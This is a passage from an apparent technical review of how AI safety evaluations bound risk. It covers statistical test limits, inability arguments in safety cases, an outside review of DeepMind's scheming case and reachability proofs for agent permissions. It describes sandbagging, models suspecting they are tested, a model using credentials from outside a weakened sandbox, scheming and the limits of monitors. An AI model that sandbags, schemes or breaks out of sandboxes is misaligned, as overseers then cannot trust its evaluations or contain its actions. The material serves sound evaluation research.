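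They build on the sequential probability ratio test, which is simple to run. Suppose the threshold is a 1 per cent leak rate and the team hopes to show that the rate is closer to 0.1 per cent. The team tracks how many times more probable the results are at 0.1 per cent than at 1 per cent. Each clean run multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each leak multiplies it by 0.1. The team accepts the lower rate when the ratio reaches 18 and rejects it when the ratio falls to about 0.1. With these stopping points, the chance of wrongly accepting an agent at the threshold is about 5 per cent, and the chance of wrongly rejecting one at 0.1 per cent is about 10 per cent. An agent that never leaks passes after 320 runs, while a fixed-length test with similar error rates needs 473 runs and allows one leak. If a leak does not end the sequential test, the team needs about 254 more clean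 runs to make up for it.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several capabilities at once, since a team that makes 20 claims at 95 per cent confidence should expect about one to be wrong if every rate is at its limit. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of claims. For M dangerous outcomes, none of which appeared in n runs, the shared limit becomes ln(M/0.05)/n. With 20 outcomes and 300 runs, that limit is 2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single outcome.

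That is a modest burden, but it requires a finite list of outcomes. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, prove that if the list of possible categories is infinite, no useful limit based only on the number of runs can hold in every case. Evaluators can still derive a limit from the pattern of outcomes they observed, provided that the rates of all the categories add up to a finite total. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting an absent capability had too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the evaluations' policy claims.

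### How far a clean result should change the odds

An upper limit exists after any number of trials, even one, so having one does not mean that the tests were informative. Kaur measures the information in a result with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Suppose that a dangerous model answers a fraction p_u of test prompts harmfully and an acceptable model half as many, so that p_s = p_u/2. After n clean prompts, the likelihood ratio is

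Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n,

and evaluators multiply their odds that the model is dangerous by this number. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p_u is 1 per cent, a clean result on all of them gives 0.073, which cuts the odds by a factor of nearly 14. If p_u is 0.1 per cent it gives 0.77, so even odds fall only to 0.77 to 1.

Solving the same formula for n gives the number of clean prompts needed to cut the odds by a chosen factor:

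| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur derives the required factor from how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the odds are even before testing, evaluators need a factor of 100.

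The table also implies that clean results are of little use below a certain harm rate. If developers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds when the harm rate is below ln 2/(100,000 × 0.5), or about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for such harms, developers should stop asking for larger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence. A laboratory that could run and grade ten million independent prompts would lower the boundary a hundredfold. Kaur does not claim that any particular category of harm lies below the boundary, because the true rates are largely unmeasured.

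Kaur calculates that, at a harm rate (p_u) of 1 per cent, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. This is easy to misread, because both results favour the model being acceptable. A dangerous model would give about 5.2 harmful answers on average and an acceptable one about 2.6, so seeing only one favours the acceptable model by a factor of about 7. A single harmful answer counts against the model only if p_u is below about 0.27 per cent. Whatever the rate, a reproduced harmful answer still proves the capability.

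### Discrimination matters more than success rate

The same arithmetic applies to a red-team campaign. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign succeeds against a dangerous model and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failed campaign divides the odds by 9. A fixed test set would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent.

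A high success rate does not by itself make a failed campaign strong evidence. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.85, five failed campaigns cut the odds by a factor of 7.6, less than the single campaign above. If both are 0.9, a failed campaign does not change the odds. Red teams often report an attack success rate, but readers cannot tell from this number alone whether the procedure identifies dangerous models or breaks nearly every model.

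To estimate q₁, evaluators need a positive control, a model they know has the capability. One option is a password-locked model, like those of Greenblatt and colleagues. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. The estimate will be too high if the model under test is sandbagging and the reference model is not.

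### A null result from the laboratory

A null result can be hard to interpret, as in the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with dangerous biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main measure was how many completed three tasks that model the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the language-model group succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

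The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. They calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would therefore find "no significant difference" about 64 per cent of the time if language models doubled those odds, and at least 95 per cent of the time if they had no effect. On its own, that result makes a doubling only about 1.5 times less likely relative to no effect.

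The intermediate results are more informative. In the language-model group, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling, but a tenfold gain on a typical task looks implausible. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few participants had finished, so it carries less weight than the planned comparison.

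The trial also tested only one kind of elicitation. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40 per cent of the language-model group never uploaded an image to a model. Safety classifiers cannot explain the small effect, because the models had none. However, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have recognised the mistakes. People with more practice, better tools or newer models might gain more. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from the most advanced models.

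### Failures too rare to test for

The same arithmetic applies to software that controls aircraft. A common requirement is that a flight-critical component should have at most a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of continuous flying. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), concluded that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level. Models that extrapolate from the rate at which programmers find and fix faults also require excessive testing.

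Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program and assuming that the versions fail independently. Experiments cannot justify that assumption at such low failure rates. A developer who puts two monitors around an AI agent faces the same problem. If each monitor catches all of 300 independent test attacks, each has a miss rate below about 1 per cent. Multiplying the two limits to claim that both monitors miss the same attack less than once in 10,000 attacks assumes that they fail independently. Testing the joint claim directly would take about 30,000 attacks, with at least one monitor catching each.

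*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that Littlewood and Strigini, also in 1993, acknowledged the limits of testing for ultra-dependable software. The international functional-safety standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of systems, although it states that the method can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

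Some AI safety thresholds are in the range that these researchers thought out of reach. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case limits the chance of a catastrophe to one in ten million per year. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 30 million years without a catastrophe. Developers can test an AI agent much faster than an aircraft, so they could show a leak rate below one in a million on a task that costs a few cents to run. For the rarest harms, they would have to combine a test bound with other evidence, such as a proof about the environment.

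### Conditions outside the sample

A strength of random sampling is that the limit does not depend on how many possibilities there are. If evaluators drew prompts at random from the 10^500 possible prompts of a hundred tokens, 300 clean runs would put an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the leak rate over the whole set. The result would be useless, though, because nearly all those prompts are gibberish. The limit applies to the distribution that evaluators sampled from, so they have to choose one that matters.

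*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) makes this choice explicit. Its method, C³LLM, places harmful and related questions in a network, links those with similar meanings, and draws whole conversations from the network at random. One version picks questions independently, another follows the links, and a third moves towards the harmful target when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses. A second language model judges the answers, and the researchers calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability that a conversation produces a catastrophic answer. For the worst model, the lower end of this interval reached 70 per cent.

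Such intervals give strong evidence of danger. Wang and colleagues accept that in a large enough space of conversations, anyone can find some that break any model, so they measure a probability instead of looking for a single failure. But a low interval would not show that a model is safe from real attackers, who can choose questions without drawing them from the network.

How far a test result carries over to use depends on how much the conditions differ. If no prompt is more than c times as likely in use as it was in testing, the leak rate in use is at most c times the rate in testing. With c = 10, the file agent's limit rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. An attacker who has found a prompt that works will send it every time, so c may be enormous, and if the test could never have drawn that prompt, no value of c is large enough. In a related result, *Certifying Capabilities from Finite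 Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) shows that the number of samples needed to certify a capability in all of several environments depends on how far the environments lie from a common centre.

Existing test sets differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. The comparison does not show how closely the test sets resemble what attackers send. Measuring that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

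More runs of the same test cannot fill this gap. For Oak, the model whose sandbagging depended on indentation, a million more runs with four-space indentation would have given the evaluators a very precise measurement of its suppressed score, but no estimate of what it could do with two-space indentation.

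## Inability arguments: from failed tests to a claimed ceiling

A statistical limit covers only the conditions that evaluators sampled. A developer who wants to claim that a model cannot cause a harm under any realistic conditions has to add assumptions to the test results. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard list of these assumptions. They are meant to support the strong conclusion that the AI could not cause a catastrophe even if the developer published its weights and removed every restriction.

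They contrast an inability argument with a control argument, which relies on measures such as monitoring. In their analogy, an infant cannot steal a diamond under any circumstances, whereas jail is all that stops an imprisoned robber from stealing it.

### The standard argument, premise by premise

The argument has six premises:

1. A red team has identified strategies by which users or the AI itself could cause the harm.
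2. For each strategy, the team has designed a proxy task, a safe stand-in that the AI would be able to do if it could carry out the strategy.
3. The AI fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the AI has at those tasks.
5. The AI will remain unable to do them throughout deployment, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the users and the AI.

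Suppose the strategy is to break into a developer's servers, and the proxy task is to spot login flaws from a list of relevant information. If the AI could break in, it could also spot the flaws, and fine-tuning would have revealed that ability. The AI still fails the proxy task after fine-tuning, so it cannot break in that way.

Red teams will inevitably miss some strategies. Barnett and Thiergart add that an AI may see threats that people would not, because its training differs so much from human learning. Clymer and colleagues reply that the red team only has to be competitive with the people who might misuse the system, so the developer must work out who those people are and what resources they have. For strategies the AI might devise by itself, they suggest testing how well it plans. But a planning test is another capability test, so a failure on it shows nothing without the same premises.

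Proxy tasks have to be necessary steps in a dangerous strategy, which makes their difficulty hard to set. Clymer and colleagues give the example of opening an account on a website that pays for small online jobs, since an AI that cannot do this is unlikely to support itself on the internet. But a slightly better model will pass without necessarily being dangerous. With a harder proxy, a model might fail the task and still carry out the strategy by an easier route. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model may also pick up a missing skill from its context while it works. Developers can respond by testing easier versions of each task, since a model that fails even those has more left to learn.

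Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a dilemma in fine-tuning on the proxy tasks. If developers train a model on the task they will test, it may learn a skill it did not have, but if they train it on other tasks, it may sandbag only on the ones in the test. Suppose they split ten dangerous tasks at random, five for training and five for testing, and the model underperforms on just one. There is an even chance that this task is in the test set, in which case the model never trained on it. A developer who would rather raise a false alarm than miss a capability can train the model on the test task and count anything it learns quickly as a capability.

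The claim that fine-tuning reliably elicits a model's capabilities is the hardest to defend. Clymer and colleagues list four ways it can fail: the model's best strategy differs from the one demonstrated, training gets stuck, the examples are too few or too similar, or the model deliberately resists. Redwood Research worries more about the ordinary failures than about deliberate resistance. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants, so training an agent to imitate people could make it worse. If a model can recognise its own text, it could also imitate human demonstrations faithfully in training, then go back to underperforming when it writes its own answer. Redwood Research suggests splicing human and model text together irregularly, so that the model cannot predict whose words come next.

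There are good reasons to expect fine-tuning to work in many cases. "Do not sandbag" is a simple habit, and Redwood Research expects a few examples to be enough to teach it, just as a few examples remove refusals. The password-locked models support this, but such experiments test only whether training recovers abilities that researchers can already observe. Researchers cannot build a test model that hides an ability they do not know how to bring out.

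Even a correct result can become outdated during deployment. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that cannot help develop a biological weapon until it has learned from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. New scaffolds can have a similar effect without changing the model. Developers can keep testing and withdraw the model if its abilities grow, but only if nobody else has the weights. Once they publish the weights, they have to rely on a forecast of the model's future abilities.

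### Substituting a stronger red team and a stronger model

Redwood Research explains what a test must do to limit risk: the developer replaces untrusted people and models with substitutes that are at least as dangerous. In symbols, let R(h, m) be the worst result that person h can get from model m on some measure of harm, such as the number of hidden flaws inserted into a company's code each month. Write u for any later user, r for the red team, m for the deployed model and m′ for the tested one. The test result limits the risk if

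R(u, m) ≤ R(r, m) ≤ R(r, m′).

The left-hand inequality means that no user gets more harm out of the deployed model than the red team could. The right-hand one means that the red team could get at least as much harm out of the tested model as out of the deployed one. The developer measures R(r, m′), usually on a proxy task, and then has to extrapolate to the real harm.

Whether the red team is strong enough depends mostly on its labour and skill. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might use a model and are more skilled on average. Such a team works about 16,000 hours a month. A million users would match that if each spent one minute looking for a weakness, but most users are not trying to cause harm, and those who are rarely work together. The greater danger is that hobbyists and researchers publish better methods.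 The red team can read these too, so it can stay ahead of lone attackers if it repeats its tests.

Evaluators compare much less favourably with a government. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators cannot know the best that a state could do, because that information is secret. Evaluators have some advantages, such as versions of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune, but these are no longer advantages if someone steals the weights. If a developer publishes the weights, evaluators would have to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, and Redwood Research doubts that any red team could do that.

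The right-hand inequality fails if the deployed model has better tools, a longer memory or newer weights than the tested one, or if the tested model deliberately underperformed (sandbagged). Redwood Research thought the models of the time were not capable of targeted sandbagging. It also thought a model that tried would face a trade-off, because sandbagging on a few tasks leaves a suspicious pattern of scores, while sandbagging on many makes it likely that ordinary training will remove the habit.

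It has become harder to claim that models are incapable of sandbagging. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic accepts that this suspicion makes the models' real-world behaviour harder to predict, although suspecting a test is not the same as sandbagging.

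### Margins below the threshold

Evaluators can allow for imperfect elicitation by requiring the model to fail by a wide margin. Clymer and colleagues measure this margin as the difference in difficulty between the hardest task the model can do and the dangerous task. If c is the measured capability, g is an allowance for the elicitation gap, d is an allowance for improvements during deployment, and T is the dangerous level, the developer needs c + g + d < T.

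Buhl and colleagues include such allowances in their illustrative safety case. Their buffer covers one year of expected improvement from scaffolding and prompting, plus additional training with about a tenth of the computing power of the original training. Once progress uses up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new case.

The allowances can be large. Suppose hacking becomes unacceptably dangerous when a model can reliably complete tasks that take a skilled human 40 hours. With the smaller of AISI's two token budgets, the best models managed tasks of about 2 hours, so the threshold appears to be 20 times their limit. With the larger budget they managed about 14 hours, which puts the threshold at less than three times their limit. If better scaffolds doubled that figure twice, the models would pass the threshold.

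A margin is weak protection because evaluators don't know g. GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00 with Naptime, so even a margin of half the scale would have been too small. Barnett and Thiergart raise a related problem with using easier tasks as an early warning, since the easier skills may not appear before the dangerous one. They recommend setting much more conservative limits than reliable evaluations would require, and halting development when a model crosses one until the developer has a more principled case for safety. They also expect strong commercial and political pressure to explain away a crossed limit.

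Margins are most convincing for weak models. Clymer and colleagues think GPT-2, an early language model that struggled to write a coherent page, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they find it hard to rule out that later changes, such as better scaffolds, will make AI systems dangerous, so they ask developers to show a large margin. They rate inability arguments as potentially strong but poorly suited to more advanced AI, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably already have some dangerous capabilities.

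### The cyber template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to hacking. It uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, which breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence such as a test result can support each. In the paper's example, the developer has to show that the AI cannot help someone with no technical expertise find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.

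The developer starts from the claim that the AI poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can list the novel attacks in advance, so the developer relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. For conventional attacks, the developer describes combinations of attacker, method and target, and tests the AI on at least the easiest ones. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the AI cannot help with the least demanding attacks, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that attacks that are harder for people are also harder for AI.

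The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. To set the pass mark, evaluators measure how non-experts and apprentices score with only internet search. The developer then reports that the AI scored below the apprentices. That score supports the claim of inability only if evaluators did not under-elicit the model. This further claim is labelled C7.x, and three more claims support it.

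| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| C8.1: evaluators put enough effort into elicitation | Independent review of the process, a watch on new agent techniques, fine-tuning | Attackers keep better techniques secret, or a state has better training data |
| C8.2: the model did not sandbag | Fine-tuning, and no sudden jump in the capabilities of successive models | A jump lets the model resist training, the demonstrations suit it badly, or the training does not generalise |
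| C8.x: these are the only important sources of under-elicitation | None; Goemans and colleagues leave it as an assumption | None listed |

The required elicitation effort depends on the attacker. Against the most sophisticated ones, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep refining prompts, scaffolds and training until spurious failures stop appearing, gains are shrinking and no known method would predictably produce a large improvement. They accept that attackers may still have secret techniques or better data that this evidence does not cover, and suggest setting lower capability thresholds as a safety margin.

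### An outside review of DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It addressed scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that the model lacked at least one of these skills.

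*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument using Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method for finding any credible doubt that could change a conclusion. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They read the case separately before comparing notes, drew a model of the system and listed ways it could cause harm. They then weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-arguments. To offset the bias of people who write their own safety cases, the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but had little other involvement.

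The reviewers first looked for severe harms that needed neither skill. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, one change passed through a privileged channel and the ordinary checks failed, without anyone having to hide anything.

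These examples are more damaging to DeepMind's headline claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", than to the narrower claim about scheming. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was less than the $1 billion the reviewers used to define severe harm. Still, the examples weaken one premise of the narrower claim. DeepMind assumed that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm, and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. If one bad change can get through by accident, a misaligned AI with the same access might get one through on purpose without being exceptionally stealthy. The reviewers found that DeepMind supported its assumption about oversight with little more than an analogy.

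Barrett and colleagues then asked how much more likely each test result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. The results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show the two skills on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in a way that mattered for deployment. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one problem, so Barrett and colleagues counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They also thought that only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support.

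Their deeper objection is that the tests record behaviour, while the claim is that the model lacks an ability. A model might fail an awareness test in the same way whether it does not understand its situation, understands but chooses not to act, or tries to act but uses the tools badly. Awareness is particularly hard to rule out this way, since a model that has it is more likely to recognise the test and has more reason to fail. In the reviewers' view, DeepMind assumed the absence it was trying to demonstrate. A deployed agent may also gain awareness from its instructions, stored memory or repeated sessions, none of which the tests covered well.

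Anthropic's sandbox tests show how much a model's behaviour can differ from its ability. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 per cent of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Yet Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. The lower rate is probably better evidence of what the model tends to do than of what it can do, and the model's more frequent suspicion of being tested makes even that interpretation less certain.

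DeepMind had itself listed sandbagging and several of the other weaknesses, published its tests, and limited the case to the model and its immediate successors within four months. The reviewers praised its openness. They also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They note that behavioural tests alone cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates that such systems need, which is a problem for every inability case built on tests. Butler and Finelli found the same limit for aircraft software. Developers can address some of the other criticisms more easily by testing the whole agent with its tools and memory, using interpretability methods to look for the ability inside the model, and narrowing the claim to what the tests measured.

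### Upper bounds and probabilistic ceilings

Barnett and Thiergart argue that more testing of the current kind would never produce an upper bound, because evaluators cannot recognise when they have reached the maximum. For example, fine-tuning could not reveal a model's ability to find a type of security flaw that nobody has thought of, since there would be nothing to train on. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that evaluations in 2024 fell short even for misuse, where evaluators only have to outperform the attackers.

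Their argument shows that failed tests cannot prove inability, but it is less persuasive as a claim that failures give evaluators almost no evidence. The judgement that GPT-2 could not run a cyberattack on a power grid rests on its failures, on the huge gap between its abilities and what the attack would require, and on general knowledge of how much scaffolds and fine-tuning improve a model. Few people would reject that judgement just because nobody had found GPT-2's best prompt. The disagreement is mainly about models close enough to a threshold that a plausible improvement would take them past it.

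For those models, a developer could claim a probabilistic ceiling, such as at most a 10 per cent chance that anyone will get the model above the threshold in the next six months. Goemans and colleagues suggest a related change to their template, which treats each claim as either true or false. They would assign each claim a probability and carry these probabilities through the argument.

If the developer has a 5 per cent doubt about each of the six premises, the probability that all six hold could be as low as 1 − 6 × 0.05, or 70 per cent. If the doubts are independent, it is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. To guarantee a probability of at least 99 per cent without assuming independence, the doubts must add up to no more than 1 per cent.

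A false premise does not always lead to catastrophe, so the remaining risk is smaller than the chance that a premise is false. But Buhl and colleagues' limit is one in ten million per year. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a premise fails, the yearly probability of catastrophe given a failure must be below about one in three million to meet that limit, even if there is no risk when the premises hold. The inability argument therefore relaxes the requirement only by a factor of about three. The rest of the case for meeting the limit has to come from safeguards, the rarity of capable attackers or other evidence.

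Probabilities can also seem more precise than they are. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative risk threshold for their template because they thought a number would suggest more rigour than the field could deliver. Barrett and colleagues likewise declined to publish numerical estimates for DeepMind's evidence because they judged that the inputs were highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

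Still, stating a probability instead of a flat "cannot" lets outsiders check a developer's record. If a company issues twenty ceilings at 95 per cent confidence, later users and researchers should exceed about one of them. If they exceed six, the company has been underestimating the elicitation gap and should widen its margins.

### Rule-out decisions in 2026

OpenAI was at first unable to rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet the threshold. In September, OpenAI declared that Astra did meet it, given the right tools and access. OpenAI needed only evidence of success to make that declaration, but would have needed an inability argument to declare Astra below Critical.

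OpenAI has since trained a version of Astra for security work, called GPT-6 Cyber. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), it outperformed Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing. A ceiling based on Astra's September scores would therefore have needed a margin for further training by November. OpenAI rates both models Critical, whereas it rated the previous security model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, High, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. Mozilla classed all 81 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox as high severity, and several generations of AI models had already helped to secure the browser.

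Anthropic has continued to rule out one capability, judging that Mythos 5.2 does not cross its CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the evidence from Anthropic's system card. Teams of experts worked on scientific problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had significant operational problems, some possibly caused by the product and its tools, so better tools might have raised the scores.

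Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not cross CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not said what higher score would have changed its decision, so outsiders cannot work out the safety margin. He disputes another negative finding in the same system card, on whether the model speeds up AI research. METR had estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for a different internal model, although Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close in capability.

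Anthropic is more explicit about uncertainty in its case on misalignment. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) grades claims with terms such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The first of the report's eight main claims is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but the report also lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. The other claims concern the models' alignment, the safeguards around them and the adequacy of the threat modelling, so the case does not depend on inability alone.

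## Reachability analysis: proving that a state cannot be reached

A developer who cannot establish the limits of an agent's abilities can still analyze what its environment allows. If the model of the environment is finite, a computer can determine this for every possible sequence of actions in finite time.

### Computing the reachable set

The procedure works on a transition system, which consists of a set of states, one or more initial states, and a list of which states can follow which in a single step. For any set of states X, write Post(X) for all the states that can follow a state in X. The analyst starts with X₀, the initial states, and repeats

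Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ ∪ Post(Xₖ)

until a round adds nothing new. After k rounds the set contains exactly the states that some sequence of at most k actions can reach. The set never shrinks and the model has finitely many states, so the process must stop. At that point every successor of a state in the set is already in the set, and no longer sequence can get out of it. Mathematicians call this a fixed point.

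These are the states that each round adds in the file example, listed by the facts that are true in them:

| Round | With the Publish tool | Without the Publish tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none true | none true |
| 1 | R; W | R; W |
| 2 | R and W | R and W |
| 3 | R, W and F | R, W and F |
| 4 | R, W, F and P | nothing new |
| 5 | nothing new | |

With the Publish action, the dangerous state appears in round four. An analyst who records which action added each state can recover the counterexample, which is reading the file, requesting write access, copying, and publishing. Without Publish, 5 of the 16 conceivable states are reachable, and P is false in all of them. The computation stops after four rounds, but the conclusion covers action sequences of any length. Unlike a limit inferred from clean test runs, it also covers every prompt and every agent, provided the model is sound.

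### Invariants

Analysts often prove safety without listing the reachable states, by proving an invariant, which is a statement that is true in every reachable state. They usually do this by induction, showing that the statement is true at the start and that no single action can make it false. Without Publish, "P is false" is easy to prove, since none of the three remaining tools changes P. Checking those three tools would be enough even if the company had a million files.

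A true invariant can fail the induction test. Suppose the company keeps Publish but refuses every request for write access. The agent can then reach only two states, one where it has read the file and one where it has not, so P stays false. But "P is false" fails the test, because Publish makes P true in any state where F is true and P is not. No sequence of actions leads to such a state, but the test also covers states that cannot be reached. The analyst has to prove something stronger, such as "W, F and P are all false". This statement passes because no action now makes W true, Copy needs W, and Publish needs F. Finding such a statement is often the hard part of a proof.

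### Models that allow too much

An over-approximation keeps proofs of safety valid but can raise false alarms. Suppose the analyst simplifies the file model by dropping R and letting Copy work whenever W is true, which leaves eight conceivable states. If the company removes Publish, three of these states are reachable and P is false in all three, so the cruder model is still enough to prove safety. If the company instead keeps Publish and removes Read, the real environment is safe because the agent can never obtain the text. But in the cruder model, the agent can request access, copy and publish in three steps. The analyst can remove this false alarm by putting R back.

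A system that relies on such a model must decide how to handle an alarm that may be false. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a checker that approves or blocks an agent's changes to its own plan. It can allow a change if even the over-approximation is safe. It denies a change if it finds a concrete counterexample or a definite structural fault, such as a new goal outside the approved task. If the unsafe behaviour might be spurious, it returns "Indeterminate" and still blocks the agent, so false alarms prevent useful work. Zhu and Wang also prove that making a sound model more precise never undoes a proof of safety, because the more precise model's behaviours are a subset of the old one's.

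### Checking up to a fixed length

Bounded model checking covers only sequences of up to k actions. With k = 3, it would find no leak in the original file environment, whose shortest leak takes four actions.

Some tools include the limit in their verdicts. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for agent permissions with a search tool that looks for bad states and useful outcomes. If the tool finds no bad state within k steps, it returns BOUNDED_SAFE when it has found at least one useful outcome and VACUOUS when it has found none, since a policy can be safe only because it keeps the agent from achieving anything. A machine-checked proof shows that the search finds exactly the states reachable within k steps, given a supplied list of possible tool results.

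A bounded check becomes a full proof if k is large enough. In a model with N states, the shortest route to any state never visits the same state twice, so it has at most N − 1 steps. In the file example, k = 15 is guaranteed to be enough, though k = 4 also works. For a model with 50 true-or-false facts, that guarantee requires k to be about 10¹⁵, so analysts usually choose k based on the computing resources they have.

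Bounding the number of steps makes failures faster to find. The checker turns the question "is there a sequence of k permitted actions that ends in a violation?" into a logical formula and gives it to a general-purpose solver. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) timed this on one small model in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. Finding a shortest violation took less than a tenth of a second at every limit up to twelve steps. Listing all 29,337 violations at seven steps took 118 seconds.

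### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Most safeguards on agents check one tool call at a time. In the file example, each of the four calls is harmless by itself, and the leak comes from the combination. Zhu and Wang give an example with two actions. An agent repairing a failed deployment may select an unreviewed version of a program, and it may direct live traffic to the selected version, but it may not do both unless it records a review in between. The request to redirect traffic is the same in the safe and unsafe sequences, so a check that examines only the current action must allow it in both or block it in both.

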